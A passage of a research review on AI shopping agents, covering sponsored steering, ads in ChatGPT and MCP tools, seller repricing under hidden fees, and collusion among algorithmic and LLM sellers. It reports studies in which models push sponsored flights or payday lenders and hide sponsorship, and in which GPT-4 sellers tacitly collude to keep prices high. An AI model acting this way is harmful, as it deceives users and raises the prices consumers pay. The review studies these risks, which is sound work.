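- **Reasoning.** More reasoning raised the rate for wealthy users by 17.5 percentage points. It seemed to lower it for poor ones, but that change wasn't statistically significant.
- **Instructions about whom to serve.** Telling a model to act only for the customer usually helped. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even with that instruction.

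The size of the commission mattered much less than the user's wealth. When Maier and colleagues repeated this part with GPT-3.5, raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by no more than seven points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80. Models' recommendations seem to depend mostly on whether the user can afford the sponsor's flight, and little on what the company earns from it. Priyanshu and colleagues found similar steering by wealth without any sponsor, so sponsorship may add to an existing tendency.

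These rates partly measure obedience, because developers train models to follow a company's instructions. A travel site is allowed to promote its partners, but the models' compliance is harder to defend when the sponsor is harmful. Wu and colleagues also had a user in financial trouble ask for advice, and told the models to promote payday lenders if this was necessary for the user's benefit. Of the ten models reported in this test, Claude 4.5 Opus almost never promoted them, and the other nine did so at least 60% of the time.

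The exact percentages are uncertain. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify some of the replies. When Maier and colleagues had three models judge the same 1,000 replies, the share found to recommend the sponsored flight was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the judge. The judges disagreed even more about whether a reply concealed the sponsorship. With GPT-4o as the judge, Maier and colleagues found a rate of 45% for GPT-4o itself, well below the roughly 71% they derive from the original study. OpenAI may have changed the model between the two studies.

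### Can the user overrule the sponsor?

Maier and colleagues also added a sentence to the user's request, asking for a neutral table comparing every flight and then for the cheapest acceptable flight. Sponsored recommendations fell from 47% to 1% across ten open models, and from 53% to zero for two OpenAI models. Telling GPT-4o in the system prompt to serve only the customer lowered its rate much less, from 45% to 26%.

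The paper's title overstates the table's role. Most of the benefit probably came from the word "cheapest", because a request for the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule, with no mention of a table, cut the rate to 2.4% for the open models. This request works for two similar flights, but someone buying headphones may not want the cheapest pair and would have to give the agent another rule that limits a sponsor's influence.

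Users also have to suspect that something is wrong. Zac and Gal gave 265 people €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep the change. Some used ordinary search, some used ChatGPT or Gemini, and some used a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive products. The last group spent over €1 more on average than the search group. Their purchases had no better ratings, and they didn't notice the steering.

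People who used the ordinary chatbots also spent more, though the difference was smaller. Zac and Gal found that chatbots favoured well-known brands, while Amazon's search favoured best-sellers. A user can therefore end up with a more expensive product even if nobody paid for the recommendation, which makes paid steering hard to detect from prices alone.

### Which providers take money from sellers?

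OpenAI launched ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. They reached $1 billion in annualised revenue in less than 200 days, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* put the number of advertisers at 20,000 in late August. By 21 October, more than 100,000 had used the ads, which were available in 89 countries (OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*).

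When OpenAI announced ChatGPT's ads, it promised to label them, keep them separate from answers and not let them influence those answers. At least the visible part of this seems to be true, since an audit cited in *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT shows ads below its response. The ads do depend on the conversation, though. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a custom language model works out what the user wants over several messages, and the system then runs an auction for the placement.

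Maier and colleagues note that Google has shown ads in its AI Overviews on desktop since May 2025. Meta's planned fee on Muse sales is different because Meta would earn it from the purchase itself.

Keeping ads separate from the answer protects a person who reads the answer and then decides, but it makes less sense for an agent that shops by itself, because nobody sees the ads. *Superplatforms are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents* (2025) argues that agents skip the ads that large platforms depend on, while the companies behind the agents gain the power to redirect what users are looking for. A provider that wants advertising revenue from these purchases would have to charge sellers for each sale or for influencing the agent's choice.

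A commission creates the strongest conflict between the provider and the user when only some sellers pay it. Suppose one shop sells headphones for $120 and pays the provider 5%, and another sells the same pair for $100 and pays nothing. If the agent picks the expensive shop, the provider earns $6 and the user pays $20 more. If both shops pay 5%, the provider earns only $1 more from the expensive shop. A uniform commission is much safer for users, though it still gives the provider a slight incentive to favor higher prices.

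The provider could also lose customers. If a subscriber is worth $240 a year, taking the $6 loses money once more than one in 40 steered purchases leads someone to cancel. But that risk only restrains a provider if its users find out about the steering, and the shoppers in Zac and Gal's experiment didn't.

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) predicts that the big platform companies will supply most agents, because they already have the users and have spent billions on AI models. Many of these companies depend on advertising revenue. An independent provider that earned money only from its users would avoid the conflict between advertisers' and users' interests, but it would have to persuade users to pay for something its rivals might give away.

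### Ads inside the agent's tools

Sellers can also reach an agent through the tools it uses. Many agents call outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to send a request to a program and get back a result. If an agent asks a shopping service for headphones, the service's operator can include a product whose seller paid for placement, possibly without the agent's provider knowing.

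Pouryousef and colleagues looked for such ads in November 2026. They contacted 101,363 open MCP servers and called tools that could only read information, to avoid buying anything or triggering charges to advertisers. They found evidence of advertising on 579 servers (0.57%), and 226 of these returned ads during the test. The count is a lower bound because they couldn't test servers that require a login, but paid results still seem rare.

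The ads that did appear were poorly disclosed. Only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads had an explicit sponsored label, and about two-thirds of the links had hidden destinations. Most of the ads that the researchers could trace to a source were ordinary affiliate links, which earn the operator a commission and may not have changed the ranking. But many tools returned quite different ads when a query showed an intention to buy, without changing how they labelled them.

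Users see an ad's label only if the model passes it on, and the models in Wu and colleagues' study often left out sponsorship information they had been given. Pouryousef and colleagues therefore propose adding a standard field to each result with the advertiser's name and the reason the ad was selected. The agent's app could show this field directly to the user, whatever the model writes. An operator could still lie in the field, but the app could check its contents against the links.

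### Can an agent's memory discipline marketplaces?

An agent that buys repeatedly could learn which marketplaces oversell their products. *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (Hong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulation based on Amazon reviews of musical instruments, video games and sports equipment. The user's agent sent each request to six marketplaces. Each marketplace proposed one product and explained why it was suitable, and the agent ranked the best three for the user.

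Two of the marketplaces gave strict product descriptions that stressed evidence and limitations, two gave balanced ones, and two exaggerated. Those that exaggerated couldn't invent facts but could play down flaws. After each purchase, a language model wrote a review on behalf of the simulated user. The agent then recorded whether the marketplace's claims had held up, and kept up to ten such records for each marketplace.

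Without these records, the two marketplaces told to exaggerate won 73% to 78% of first places, although they made a third of the proposals. With the records, their share fell to between 36% and 41%. The agent was never told which two these were, so it must have relied on the results of earlier purchases.

Users' purchases changed much less. Hong and colleagues measured how often each simulated user chose a product that the real user had bought and rated highly. Memory raised that rate by 5.8 percentage points in the mixed market, and by 2.3 to 3.6 points in markets with only two kinds of marketplace. One reason is that users could choose any of the three products on the shortlist, so a change in the top-ranked product didn't always change what they bought. Memory might help more if the agent bought its first choice automatically, but Hong and colleagues didn't test this.

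The simulation's conditions also favoured memory. In the main comparison, 12 simulated users shared 1,200 requests in each product category, or about 100 each, and few people buy that many products in a category such as musical instruments. A provider could solve this by pooling all its users' experiences, and one as large as Meta would quickly learn about a bad marketplace. But the simulated marketplaces never changed their behaviour in response to the records. Real ones could build a good record by behaving well and then exploit it, as some sellers in Lei and colleagues' market planned to do.

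Memory also offers little protection when the provider has sponsors of its own. The provider's software keeps the records and sets how much weight they get, so it could still rank a sponsor with a bad record first.

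## How do sellers reprice once many buyers have agents?

Agents still place too few orders for anyone to have observed a real market adjusting to them, so the evidence comes from theory and simulations. In the most detailed simulation, sellers raised their advertised prices and cut their hidden fees. Buyers with agents kept about two-thirds of their initial savings, and buyers without agents paid about the same as before. Older theory predicts instead that buyers without agents will pay more. The outcome depends largely on whether sellers keep their hidden fees.

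### Who pays for a hidden fee?

Many shops add a contingent fee, a charge outside the headline price that buyers can avoid, for example by unticking a box. In *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006), the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson explained why competition doesn't get rid of these fees. Competing shops use the revenue from buyers who overlook the fee to lower their headline prices, so those buyers subsidise the ones who notice the fee and avoid it.

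Suppose headphones cost a shop $60 and competition leaves it no profit. It adds pre-ticked damage cover for $10, which costs it nothing to provide. If everyone pays for the cover, the shop breaks even at a headline price of $50. If half the buyers get agents that untick the box, the shop collects an average of only $5 in fees per pair, so its headline price has to rise by $5. In general,

break-even headline price = $60 − $10 × share of buyers who pay the fee

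| Buyers with agents | Headline price | Total with an agent | Total without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | | $60 |
| 10% | $51 | $51 | $61 |
| 50% | $55 | $55 | $65 |
| 90% | $59 | $59 | $69 |
| All | $60 | $60 | |

When half the buyers have agents, those buyers pay $5 less than before and the others pay $5 more. The first people to get agents save the most, and once everyone has one, they all pay $60 again. But at every stage, buying without an agent costs $10 more than buying with one. At the current rate of about one agent order in 2,000, the headline price would rise by half a cent.

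A rival could drop the cover and charge a flat $60, but it would struggle against shops with a headline price of $55. Buyers who overlook the fee think they are paying $55, and buyers with agents do pay $55. The rival wouldn't gain much by exposing the trick either, because buyers who learned about it could go to a $55 shop and untick the box. The $55 shops keep this advantage only if the fee is easy to avoid. If a shop won't remove the cover, its total is $65, and an agent that compares totals will choose the rival at $60.

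*Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) cites a randomised field experiment by Benjamin Lu and colleagues (2025) in an online marketplace with drip pricing, where sellers reveal parts of the price one at a time. A shopping tool that showed the full price eliminated most of the overcharge for its users. The experiment is better evidence than a simulation, but it concerns individual users and can't show how sellers would reprice if half their customers had the tool.

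Sellers don't always recover everything they lose. Huang and Xiao also cite research on US credit cards by Agarwal and colleagues (2015), which found that when some fees were banned, lenders recovered at most part of the lost revenue by raising more visible prices.

### A simulated car-rental market

To see how sellers might respond to agents, Huang and Xiao simulated a car-rental market in which language models played six sellers and 200 renters. A rental costs the seller $80 a day, but the advertised rate is about $70, so the seller depends on two fees:

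- **A refuelling charge of up to $15.** The renter can avoid it only by spending an hour of the day refuelling the car, which no software can do for them.
- **A pre-ticked add-on of up to $12.** The renter or an agent can cancel it online in two minutes, but the deadline is buried in a twenty-clause agreement.

Each renter has appointments and errands to fit into one day. A renter who fails to book a car takes taxis instead, for $120.

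Every period, each seller sees its accounts and a daily rate recommended by a pricing tool. The seller then chooses a rate within 10% of the recommendation, sets both fees and decides where to disclose them. It can make the add-on harder to cancel, for example by requiring a phone call, or earn a transparency badge by listing both fees and keeping cancellation easy. Sellers can't tell which renters have agents.

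Huang and Xiao first ran each market for eight periods without agents, then copied it and ran the copies for 24 more. In some copies, half the renters got agents. Sellers could change their terms in some copies but not in others. The copies shared the same renters and random events, which made it easier to isolate the effect of the agents. One renter in ten got no agent in any copy, and Huang and Xiao used this group to measure how agents affected people without them.

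When the sellers were prevented from adapting, agents saved the renters who used them $13.70 a day. After the sellers adapted, the saving was $8.70. About $5.00 of this came from cheaper rentals. The other $3.70 came from avoiding the taxi fares that renters paid when they failed to book a car, which happened on 15% of days without agents and almost never with them.

The agents helped mainly by getting tasks done. In separate tests, renters without agents read the terms on 82.5% of days but cancelled the add-on in time on only 36% of rentals. An agent with permission to cancel raised that rate to 97%. An agent that could only give advice and set reminders raised it to 93%, because renters followed a specific plan once they had approved it.

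Before running these markets, Huang and Xiao forecast the results by replacing the language models with fixed rules based on the models' behaviour in tests. The forecast got the direction of the main changes right but overestimated how strongly sellers would respond.

| Result per day of renting | Forecast | Average of 30 markets |
|---|---|---|
| Saving with an agent, first day | $13.80 | $13.30 |
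| Saving with an agent, after sellers adapted | $5.60 | $8.70 |
| Rise in the advertised rate | $9.60 | $4.40 |
| Lost fee revenue that sellers recovered | 66% | 55% |
| Extra spending by people without agents | $3.60 | $0.40 |

The last figure has a 95% confidence interval from −$0.60 to $1.30, so there was no detectable cost to people without agents in the simulation. They paid a higher daily rate, but the sellers also cut both fees for everyone, and the share of these renters' rentals on which they paid for the add-on fell by 30 percentage points. In 19% of cases, a seller charged no fees, which almost never happened without agents. Charging no fees is like the shop in the headphone example dropping the cover and charging everyone $60, so that people without agents pay the same as before.

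Sellers could have protected the add-on by requiring a phone call to cancel it. In the tests, this requirement cut the rate of timely cancellation with an agent from as much as 97% to 13%, though an agent that could make the call would presumably do better. Few of the simulated sellers tried it. On average, 5.6 of the six sellers held the transparency badge at any time, and they would have lost it by obstructing cancellation.

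### How far to trust the rental market

Those sellers had good reason to want the badge, because their AI customers read the terms. Human shoppers rarely do, and Huang and Xiao cite a field study in which only 0.1% to 1% of them opened a software licence. They had planned to disqualify any model that read the terms too much, but every model they tried did, so they went ahead under a fallback rule. They acknowledge that their results apply to buyers that read heavily but often fail to act on what they read.

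Real shoppers are more like the renters in another version of Huang and Xiao's market, which were simple programs that never read the terms. In that version, about half the sellers obstructed cancellation, and people without agents paid $5.60 more a day. That estimate is uncertain, but it is a good reason not to apply the reassuring result to real shops.

The sellers' behaviour also depended on which language model played them. When Huang and Xiao replaced only the sellers' model, the new sellers charged no fees in 87% of cases. When a different family of models played every role, people without agents spent $4.70 less a day after agents arrived. Across seven versions of the market, people without agents tended to do worse in those where sellers had earned more from fees before agents arrived.

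In six markets, Huang and Xiao let the pricing tool set the fees. Sellers then charged no fees in 89% of cases, and the saving from having an agent fell from $10.40 to $5.10 because there were fewer fees to avoid. An agent provider that advertises savings on fees could therefore lose that selling point as sellers adapt.

Even the main result, an average over 30 markets, is less certain than it looks. In the first ten markets, people without agents paid $1.71 more a day, and the interval narrowly excluded zero. In the next twenty, they paid $0.28 less. Two runs of the same market without agents could differ by about $2.60, and prices were still changing when the simulation ended. The $3.70 saving on taxis also depends on language models failing to book a car, and people might fail much less often.

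### When a more accurate agent leads to higher prices

The agent that is best at comparing complicated offers doesn't necessarily get its user the lowest prices. In *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, Ning (2026) simulated two subscription sellers whose contracts combine monthly charges, usage allowances, credits and setup fees. Each seller chooses a monthly markup of 0, 4 or 8 units of simulated money. It also chooses whether to describe its contract plainly, with the clauses reordered, or with amounts that need converting, such as annual charges. The two sellers' choices can combine in 81 ways.

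A small language model, Qwen3-8B, chose one of the two subscriptions or neither in 48 scenarios with different contracts. Ning tested several versions of this buyer. Two read the contracts unaided, with different limits on how long they could reason. A third wrote formulas for the two total prices, and ordinary software evaluated them and picked the better offer. A fourth received both correct totals but still had to choose.

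| Buyer | Made the best choice | Average surplus over all 81 combinations | Worst-case surplus in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, short reasoning | 33% | −2.39 | −31.00 |
| Unaided, longer reasoning | 58% | 15.30 | −1.12 |
| With a calculator | 84% | 31.90 | 32.92 |
| With correct totals | 69% | 26.89 | 53.06 |

The last column accounts for the sellers' incentives and deducts a small charge for computing. Ning looked for correlated equilibria, which are patterns of choices, possibly coordinated by a shared signal, that neither seller could profit by abandoning. The worst case is the equilibrium that leaves the buyer with the least surplus.

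The calculator made the best choice more often than the buyer with correct totals, and its mistakes cost less on average. It still ended up with 20 units less in equilibrium, because the sellers added a markup of 4 when they faced the calculator and none when they faced the buyer with correct totals.

Suppose the rival seller adds a markup of 4 and reorders its clauses. Against the calculator, a seller that does the same earns an average of 28.23, but would earn only 20.40 if it cut its markup to zero. Against a buyer with correct totals, a seller with a plainly worded contract would raise its profit from 31.87 to 34.20 by making the same cut.

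The calculator's remaining mistakes came partly from errors in reading the contracts. In one scenario, the two subscriptions cost 166.8 and 288 and were worth 288 and 348 to the buyer, so the first was the better deal, with a surplus of 121.2 instead of 60. But the model left terms out of its formulas and got total costs of 129 and 162, so the software chose the second.

Ning proves that a seller gains nothing from complicated wording when the buyer is perfect. Making an imperfect buyer more accurate can still leave sellers with profitable mistakes to exploit. In a smaller test with 12 scenarios, letting the unaided model reason for much longer raised its accuracy to 87%, slightly above the calculator's 82%, but its worst-case surplus was −4.25, compared with 18.14 for the calculator.

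The calculator's disadvantage of 20 units is uncertain. Ning drew 1,000 new samples from the 48 scenarios, with some scenarios repeated and others left out, and solved for the equilibrium again each time. The middle 95% of the differences ran from −13.32 to 33.77, and the negative values are samples in which the calculator did better than the buyer with correct totals.

The range is so wide partly because an equilibrium can change abruptly. A slightly different set of scenarios can make another markup more profitable, and the buyer then pays that markup every month. In the example with correct totals, cutting the markup raised the seller's profit by only 2.33, and a different sample could plausibly reverse that gain. Leaving out any single scenario made little difference, but resampling changes many at once.

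Ning also worked out the sellers' strategies on 32 scenarios and tested them, unchanged, on the other 16. On those 16, the buyer with correct totals did better by 25.51 units (interval 10.69 to 42.08). This result is clearer, but the test didn't let the sellers adapt, and some could have earned more by changing their strategy.

The study used one small model and only three possible markups. It also assumed that somebody supplies correct totals for free, which may be hard to arrange when a contract's cost depends on future usage.

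### Will prices in general rise or fall?

*The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), argues that AI agents should greatly reduce the time and effort of buying. The effect on prices is harder to predict, and economists reach different conclusions depending on what they assume sellers can do.

In Fu and Hu's *Strategic Buying Agents* (2026), sellers don't respond to agents. The agent has a deadline and decides whether to buy now or wait for a lower price. Suppose the price of headphones changes every week, with any price from $90 to $120 equally likely, and the user needs a pair within three weeks. In the third week, the agent has to accept the current price, which averages $105, so in the second week it should buy only below $105. With that rule, an agent that waits past the first week pays $101.25 on average, so in the first week it should buy only below $101.25.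 An agent that follows this strategy pays about $99 on average, $6 less than someone who always buys in the first week.

Fu and Hu worked out similar rules for prices that change at random moments and for agents that have less information about how prices move. They tested the rules on the price histories of 367 Amazon products. Their results suggest that a language model is more useful for choosing a rule and setting its inputs than for deciding when to buy.

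If half of a shop's customers waited like this, the shop would probably change its prices. It may hold sales to attract bargain hunters while other customers pay full price. If agents bought mostly during sales, the shop might offer smaller discounts or hold fewer sales. The $6 saving is therefore a better guide to what early users would save than to what buyers would save once agents are common.

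Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Markets*, let sellers change their prices. In their model, buyers pay a cost to inspect a business and find out whether it meets their requirements, but learn about its quality only by buying. Buyers inspect businesses in order of this score, provided that it is positive:

value if satisfied × expected quality − price − inspection cost / chance of meeting the requirements

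If an inspection costs $5 of the buyer's time and one business in five meets the requirements, the last term is $25. If an agent cuts the inspection cost to 50 cents, the term falls to $2.50. More businesses are then worth inspecting, and the extra competition helps buyers. Lucier and colleagues prove that cheaper search doesn't reduce consumer surplus, though only for markets where the businesses that buyers keep inspecting are all equally good.

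Agents can also make each inspection more informative, which may raise prices. Suppose two shops sell different headphones, and each shop pays $60 for a pair. Each pair has a 50% chance of suiting a particular user, who would value it at $200 if it did and at nothing if it didn't. If the agent can't tell in advance whether a pair will suit the user, each pair is worth $100 on average. The shops compete the price down to $60, and the user gains $40 on average.

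Now suppose the agent can tell which pairs will suit the user. A shop whose headphones suit the user has a 50% chance of facing no competition. It could charge $200 and sell only when the other pair is unsuitable, for an average profit of $70. It therefore has no reason to charge less than $130, since at that price it would make $70 even if the sale were certain. Prices end up between $130 and $200. The total gain to buyers and sellers rises from $40 to $105, because people no longer buy headphones that don't suit them, but the user's average gain falls to $35.

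In Lucier and colleagues' model, later buyers find good businesses more easily if the marketplace records why each business failed an inspection, but prices still rise. The model assumes that agents act faithfully and that all buyers have the same search costs, so it can't show how people with agents affect people without them.

*The Welfare Impact of Delegating Choice to Large Language Models* (Yann Delaprez and Ali Hortaçsu, 2026) models two sellers whose customers can let a language model choose for them. According to Huang and Xiao's summary, delegation moves surplus between customers who delegate and those who don't, because both groups pay the same price.

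The rule linking prices to elasticity shows how this can happen. At an elasticity of 3, a shop whose headphones cost it $60 charges $90. If half of its customers then get agents with an elasticity of 5, the most profitable single price falls to about $79, and people without agents save $11. If the agents are instead less sensitive to price than people are, with an elasticity of 2, that price rises to about $101, and everyone pays more, including people without agents.

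Some buyers can lose even when buyers as a whole gain. In *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, an AI assistant that brings outside products into a marketplace can raise both the marketplace's profit and total consumer surplus, but some buyers are worse off, partly because the marketplace's own sellers raise their prices.

Airlines also earn money from charges that they add during booking. *Agentic AI and Airline Pricing* (Khaled and Ahmed Abdelghany, 2026) simulated this. According to Huang and Xiao, the simulated airlines earned these charges only from people who still booked for themselves. If 90% of passengers used agents, a $10 charge would bring in an average of $1 per passenger. An airline might then drop the charge, as many of Huang and Xiao's rental sellers did, or raise it for those who still pay.

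An AI agent that negotiates for its user may also benefit the people it deals with. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), an experiment on bargaining between several parties, compared AI that advised or coached people with AI that negotiated for them. It reports that the negotiating agents made proposals that could leave some participants better off and none worse off.

Many of the effects on people without agents depend on sellers charging everyone the same headline price. If the shop with the $10 damage cover could recognise agents, it could charge their users $60 for the headphones and keep the price at $50 for everyone else. People who overlooked the fee would still pay $60 in total, so agents would no longer raise the price they pay. But agent users would also pay $60 and lose their saving.

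## Do AI buyers make collusion among sellers easier or harder?

AI buyers could make collusion among sellers either easier or harder, and nobody has documented sellers colluding against AI buyers in a real market. The evidence comes from markets where sellers use pricing software and the buyers are people, and from simulations. In some simulations, prices stay high even when every buyer goes to the cheapest seller, so good comparison shopping isn't enough to prevent collusion.

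This section is about tacit collusion between rival sellers. A marketplace and its sellers can also exploit the same biased agent, as in Affonso's model, but that is a separate problem.

### Why undercutting can stop paying

Suppose two shops sell the same headphones, which cost them $60 a pair. Each week 100 people buy a pair from whichever shop is cheaper, as long as the price is no more than $120. If both shops charge $120, each sells 50 pairs and makes a $3,000 profit a week.

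One shop now cuts its price to $119. It sells all 100 pairs and makes $5,900, which is $2,900 more than before. If the other shop responds a week later by dropping its price to $60 and keeping it there, neither shop makes any profit from then on. The first shop has then gained $2,900 once, but makes $3,000 a week less than it did before the cut.

Whether the cut was worth it depends on how much the shop cares about later profits. Let δ be the value to the shop, today, of a dollar it will earn next week. Keeping the price at $120 is better when

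δ ≥ (profit from undercutting − collusive profit) / (profit from undercutting − price-war profit)

Here the threshold is (5,900 − 3,000)/(5,900 − 0), or 0.49. Few businesses value next week's dollar at less than 49 cents, so both shops leave the price alone. Neither shop has to start a price war, as long as each expects one if it undercuts the other. The war wouldn't need to last forever either, since two weeks without profit would cost a shop more than the $2,900 it gains by undercutting.

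Fast software makes undercutting even less attractive. If the rival's program checks prices every hour and copies any cut, the first shop is the only one charging $119 for an hour and earns about $17 extra. After that both shops charge $119, and each makes $50 a week less than before. Schwartz (2026), in the Stanford Law Review, argues that price-matching programs like this can keep prices up without any agreement or intent, and that online retailers can set one up in a few clicks.

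### Programs that learn to punish

Pricing software can learn the punishment without being programmed to use it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let pairs of sellers learn prices by Q-learning, the trial-and-error method that Affonso also used.

In each period, both sellers chose from 15 prices, and each remembered only the two prices from the period before. They had no information about demand and no instruction to cooperate. They chose at random at first, then increasingly chose whichever price had earned the most. The products differed slightly, so a price cut didn't win every customer. For headphones that cost the sellers $60, the competitive price would be about $88, and a single owner of both shops would charge about $116.

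Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting of the program and let each session continue until neither seller's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. They then measured

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The gain averaged between 70% and 90%, depending on the settings.

High profits alone don't prove collusion, because the programs might have failed to discover that a price cut is profitable. So Calvano and colleagues also ran versions in which collusion shouldn't work. When they made the sellers give much less weight to future profits, the gain fell to 16%, and most of that could be due to the coarse list of prices. Sellers with no memory, which couldn't punish price cuts, also made only modest gains. In the ordinary sessions, a price cut led to a period of low prices and then a gradual return to high ones. This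 is good evidence that the programs had learned to punish price cuts, at least in this market.

### German petrol stations

Some of the best evidence from outside simulations comes from petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied what happened to the stations' margins.

Assad and colleagues didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Most of the changes they found happened around the time the software became widespread. But a station might also adopt software because its market was already changing, which would make it hard to tell cause from effect. So they used adoption decisions at the brand's headquarters to predict adoption at each station, since headquarters is less likely to be reacting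 to one local market.

The 2020 working paper by Assad and co-authors gives these estimates:

| Local market | Change in margin |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | None |
| Competing stations, on average | +9% |
| Two stations, one adopts | None |
| Two stations, both adopt | +28% |

Margins rose only where two programs faced each other, as one would expect if the software weakened competition. If it had only helped stations forecast demand, a station without competitors should have gained too. A 28% higher margin raises the price by much less than 28%. On headphones that cost the seller $60 and sell for $90, it would add $8.40.

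The study infers adoption from prices and can't show whether the programs learned to punish price cuts or just matched prices quickly.

### Language models as sellers

Q-learning sellers need a very long training period that language models don't. With typical settings, Calvano and colleagues' sellers took an average of 850,000 periods to settle down, or 97 years if prices change once an hour, though they started to raise prices much earlier.

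In nearly the same market, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer's *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) had separate copies of GPT-4 set prices for the two shops. In each of 300 periods, each copy was given up to 100 past periods of both shops' prices and its own sales and profits, along with the notes it had written in the previous period. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they didn't mention cooperation or that the rival was also a language model. The two sellers could communicate only through their prices.

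Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts. One prompt repeated that the model shouldn't undermine profitability. The other pointed out that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level, and to profits close to a monopolist's. A merchant could write either prompt without thinking about collusion.

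The models may have kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in their notes mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To check that this affected prices, Fish and colleagues restarted the simulations from an earlier point and replaced a model's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The model then set substantially higher prices, while a sentence about undercutting lowered them. Since nothing else had changed, avoiding price wars must explain part of the high prices, though perhaps not most of them.

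The main experiment used a model from 2023, but the result also held for GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort. More capable sellers may therefore be no more competitive.

### What breaks collusion up?

The two sellers in these experiments were usually nearly identical. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) used sellers that differed from each other, based on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. They called a seller patient if it was prompted to maximise profit over a long period, and myopic if it was prompted to consider only the short term.

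| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient | 22% |
| Two myopic | About 0% |
| One patient, one myopic | 10% |
| Two patient, one with less data on rivals' prices | 7% |
| One patient, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One patient, one Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| One large model, one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient | 36% |
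| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |

These results fit the two-shop example. A myopic seller has a low δ, so the threat of a price war doesn't stop it from undercutting. A seller that can't see its rival's past prices can't tell when to punish undercutting. But the collusion was less fragile than the word "fragile" suggests. Three sellers raised prices more than two did, and pairing a large model with a smaller one did little to prevent collusion, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. Even 7% on a $90 pair of headphones is about $6.

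Other differences between sellers can strengthen collusion. Siegieda (2026) describes simulations in which Q-learning sellers with unequal memories colluded more stably than sellers with equal memories. Similarity between sellers is still more worrying. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) shows in a model that consumers do worse as competing sellers' predictions become more alike, which can happen when sellers build on the same pre-trained model. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) models two sellers that rely on the same language model and finds that settings chosen to make its output consistent can lead them to collude.

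Instructions not to collude have mixed results. Keppo and colleagues found that models responded to them, but a written ban did not reliably reduce collusion in *Institutional AI* (2026) by Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, where sellers chose quantities instead of prices.

A person who sets prices by hand can also disrupt collusion. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, study a theoretical market where AI sellers start from any stable pattern of prices, including a collusive one. One seller then switches to a simple rule that, over time, does about as well as the best fixed price would have. This stands for a human. If that seller had been earning no more than the median, the average market price, on a scale from 0 (cost) to 1 (the highest possible price), can be at most about

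(ln N + 1)/N

where N is the number of sellers. For headphones that cost $60 and are worth $120, the limit is $111 with two sellers, $80 with ten and $63 with a hundred. One human therefore makes little difference in a small market. The result also fails if the AI sellers can adapt to whichever seller has switched, in which case prices can stay high however many sellers there are.

The human in this model is a seller, so the model doesn't show that shoppers or their agents can break collusion. Its buyers always choose the lowest price, as an ideal comparison agent would, but the AI sellers can start out charging the maximum price.

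### Do simulated sellers resemble real ones?

Economists still disagree about how much of this would happen outside a simulation, as the review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) notes. Fish and colleagues, citing den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel's critique *Artificial Collusion* and other work, list two common objections to Q-learning: its training is too long and costly, and competitors can easily exploit it. A real shop that experimented with random prices for months would lose a lot of money.

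Another objection is that many learning programs don't collude. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired seven standard programs in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. After ten million periods, prices were near the competitive level in 20 of the 21 pairings that excluded a method called UCB. UCB, which favours prices it has seldom tried, kept prices close to the maximum when both sellers used it. So the best-known study probably made collusion look more likely than it is by using Q-learning.

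Bichler and colleagues then tested language models in the same market. Two sellers kept prices high when each seller's model read the full price history, including its rival's prices, and set a new price every period. They moved towards the competitive price when the models read only a summary and updated their pricing plans every 25 periods. The same model can therefore collude or compete depending on the software around it. Nobody knows which arrangement real shops will choose, though using a summary every 25 periods costs less.

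Language models also earned more than standard learning programs that were still experimenting, which gives shops a reason to adopt them. The objection that no sensible business would use these sellers is therefore weaker for language models than for Q-learning. But Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their market is simple. The set of sellers is fixed, so no new shop can open to take advantage of the high price.

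### What if every buyer compares prices?

AI buyers change both what a shop gains by undercutting its rival and what it loses in the price war that follows. In a new version of the headphone example, only some of the 100 buyers compare prices, and the rest are loyal and split evenly between the two shops. A shop that undercuts wins all the buyers who compare. In a price war, it can still charge its loyal customers $120, so ordinary competition never pushes its profit below what they bring in.

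| Buyers who compare | Extra profit in the week of the cut | Profit lost per week of price war | Lowest δ that sustains $120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $245 | $300 | 0.45 |
| 30% | $835 | $900 | 0.48 |
| 100% | $2,900 | $3,000 | 0.49 |

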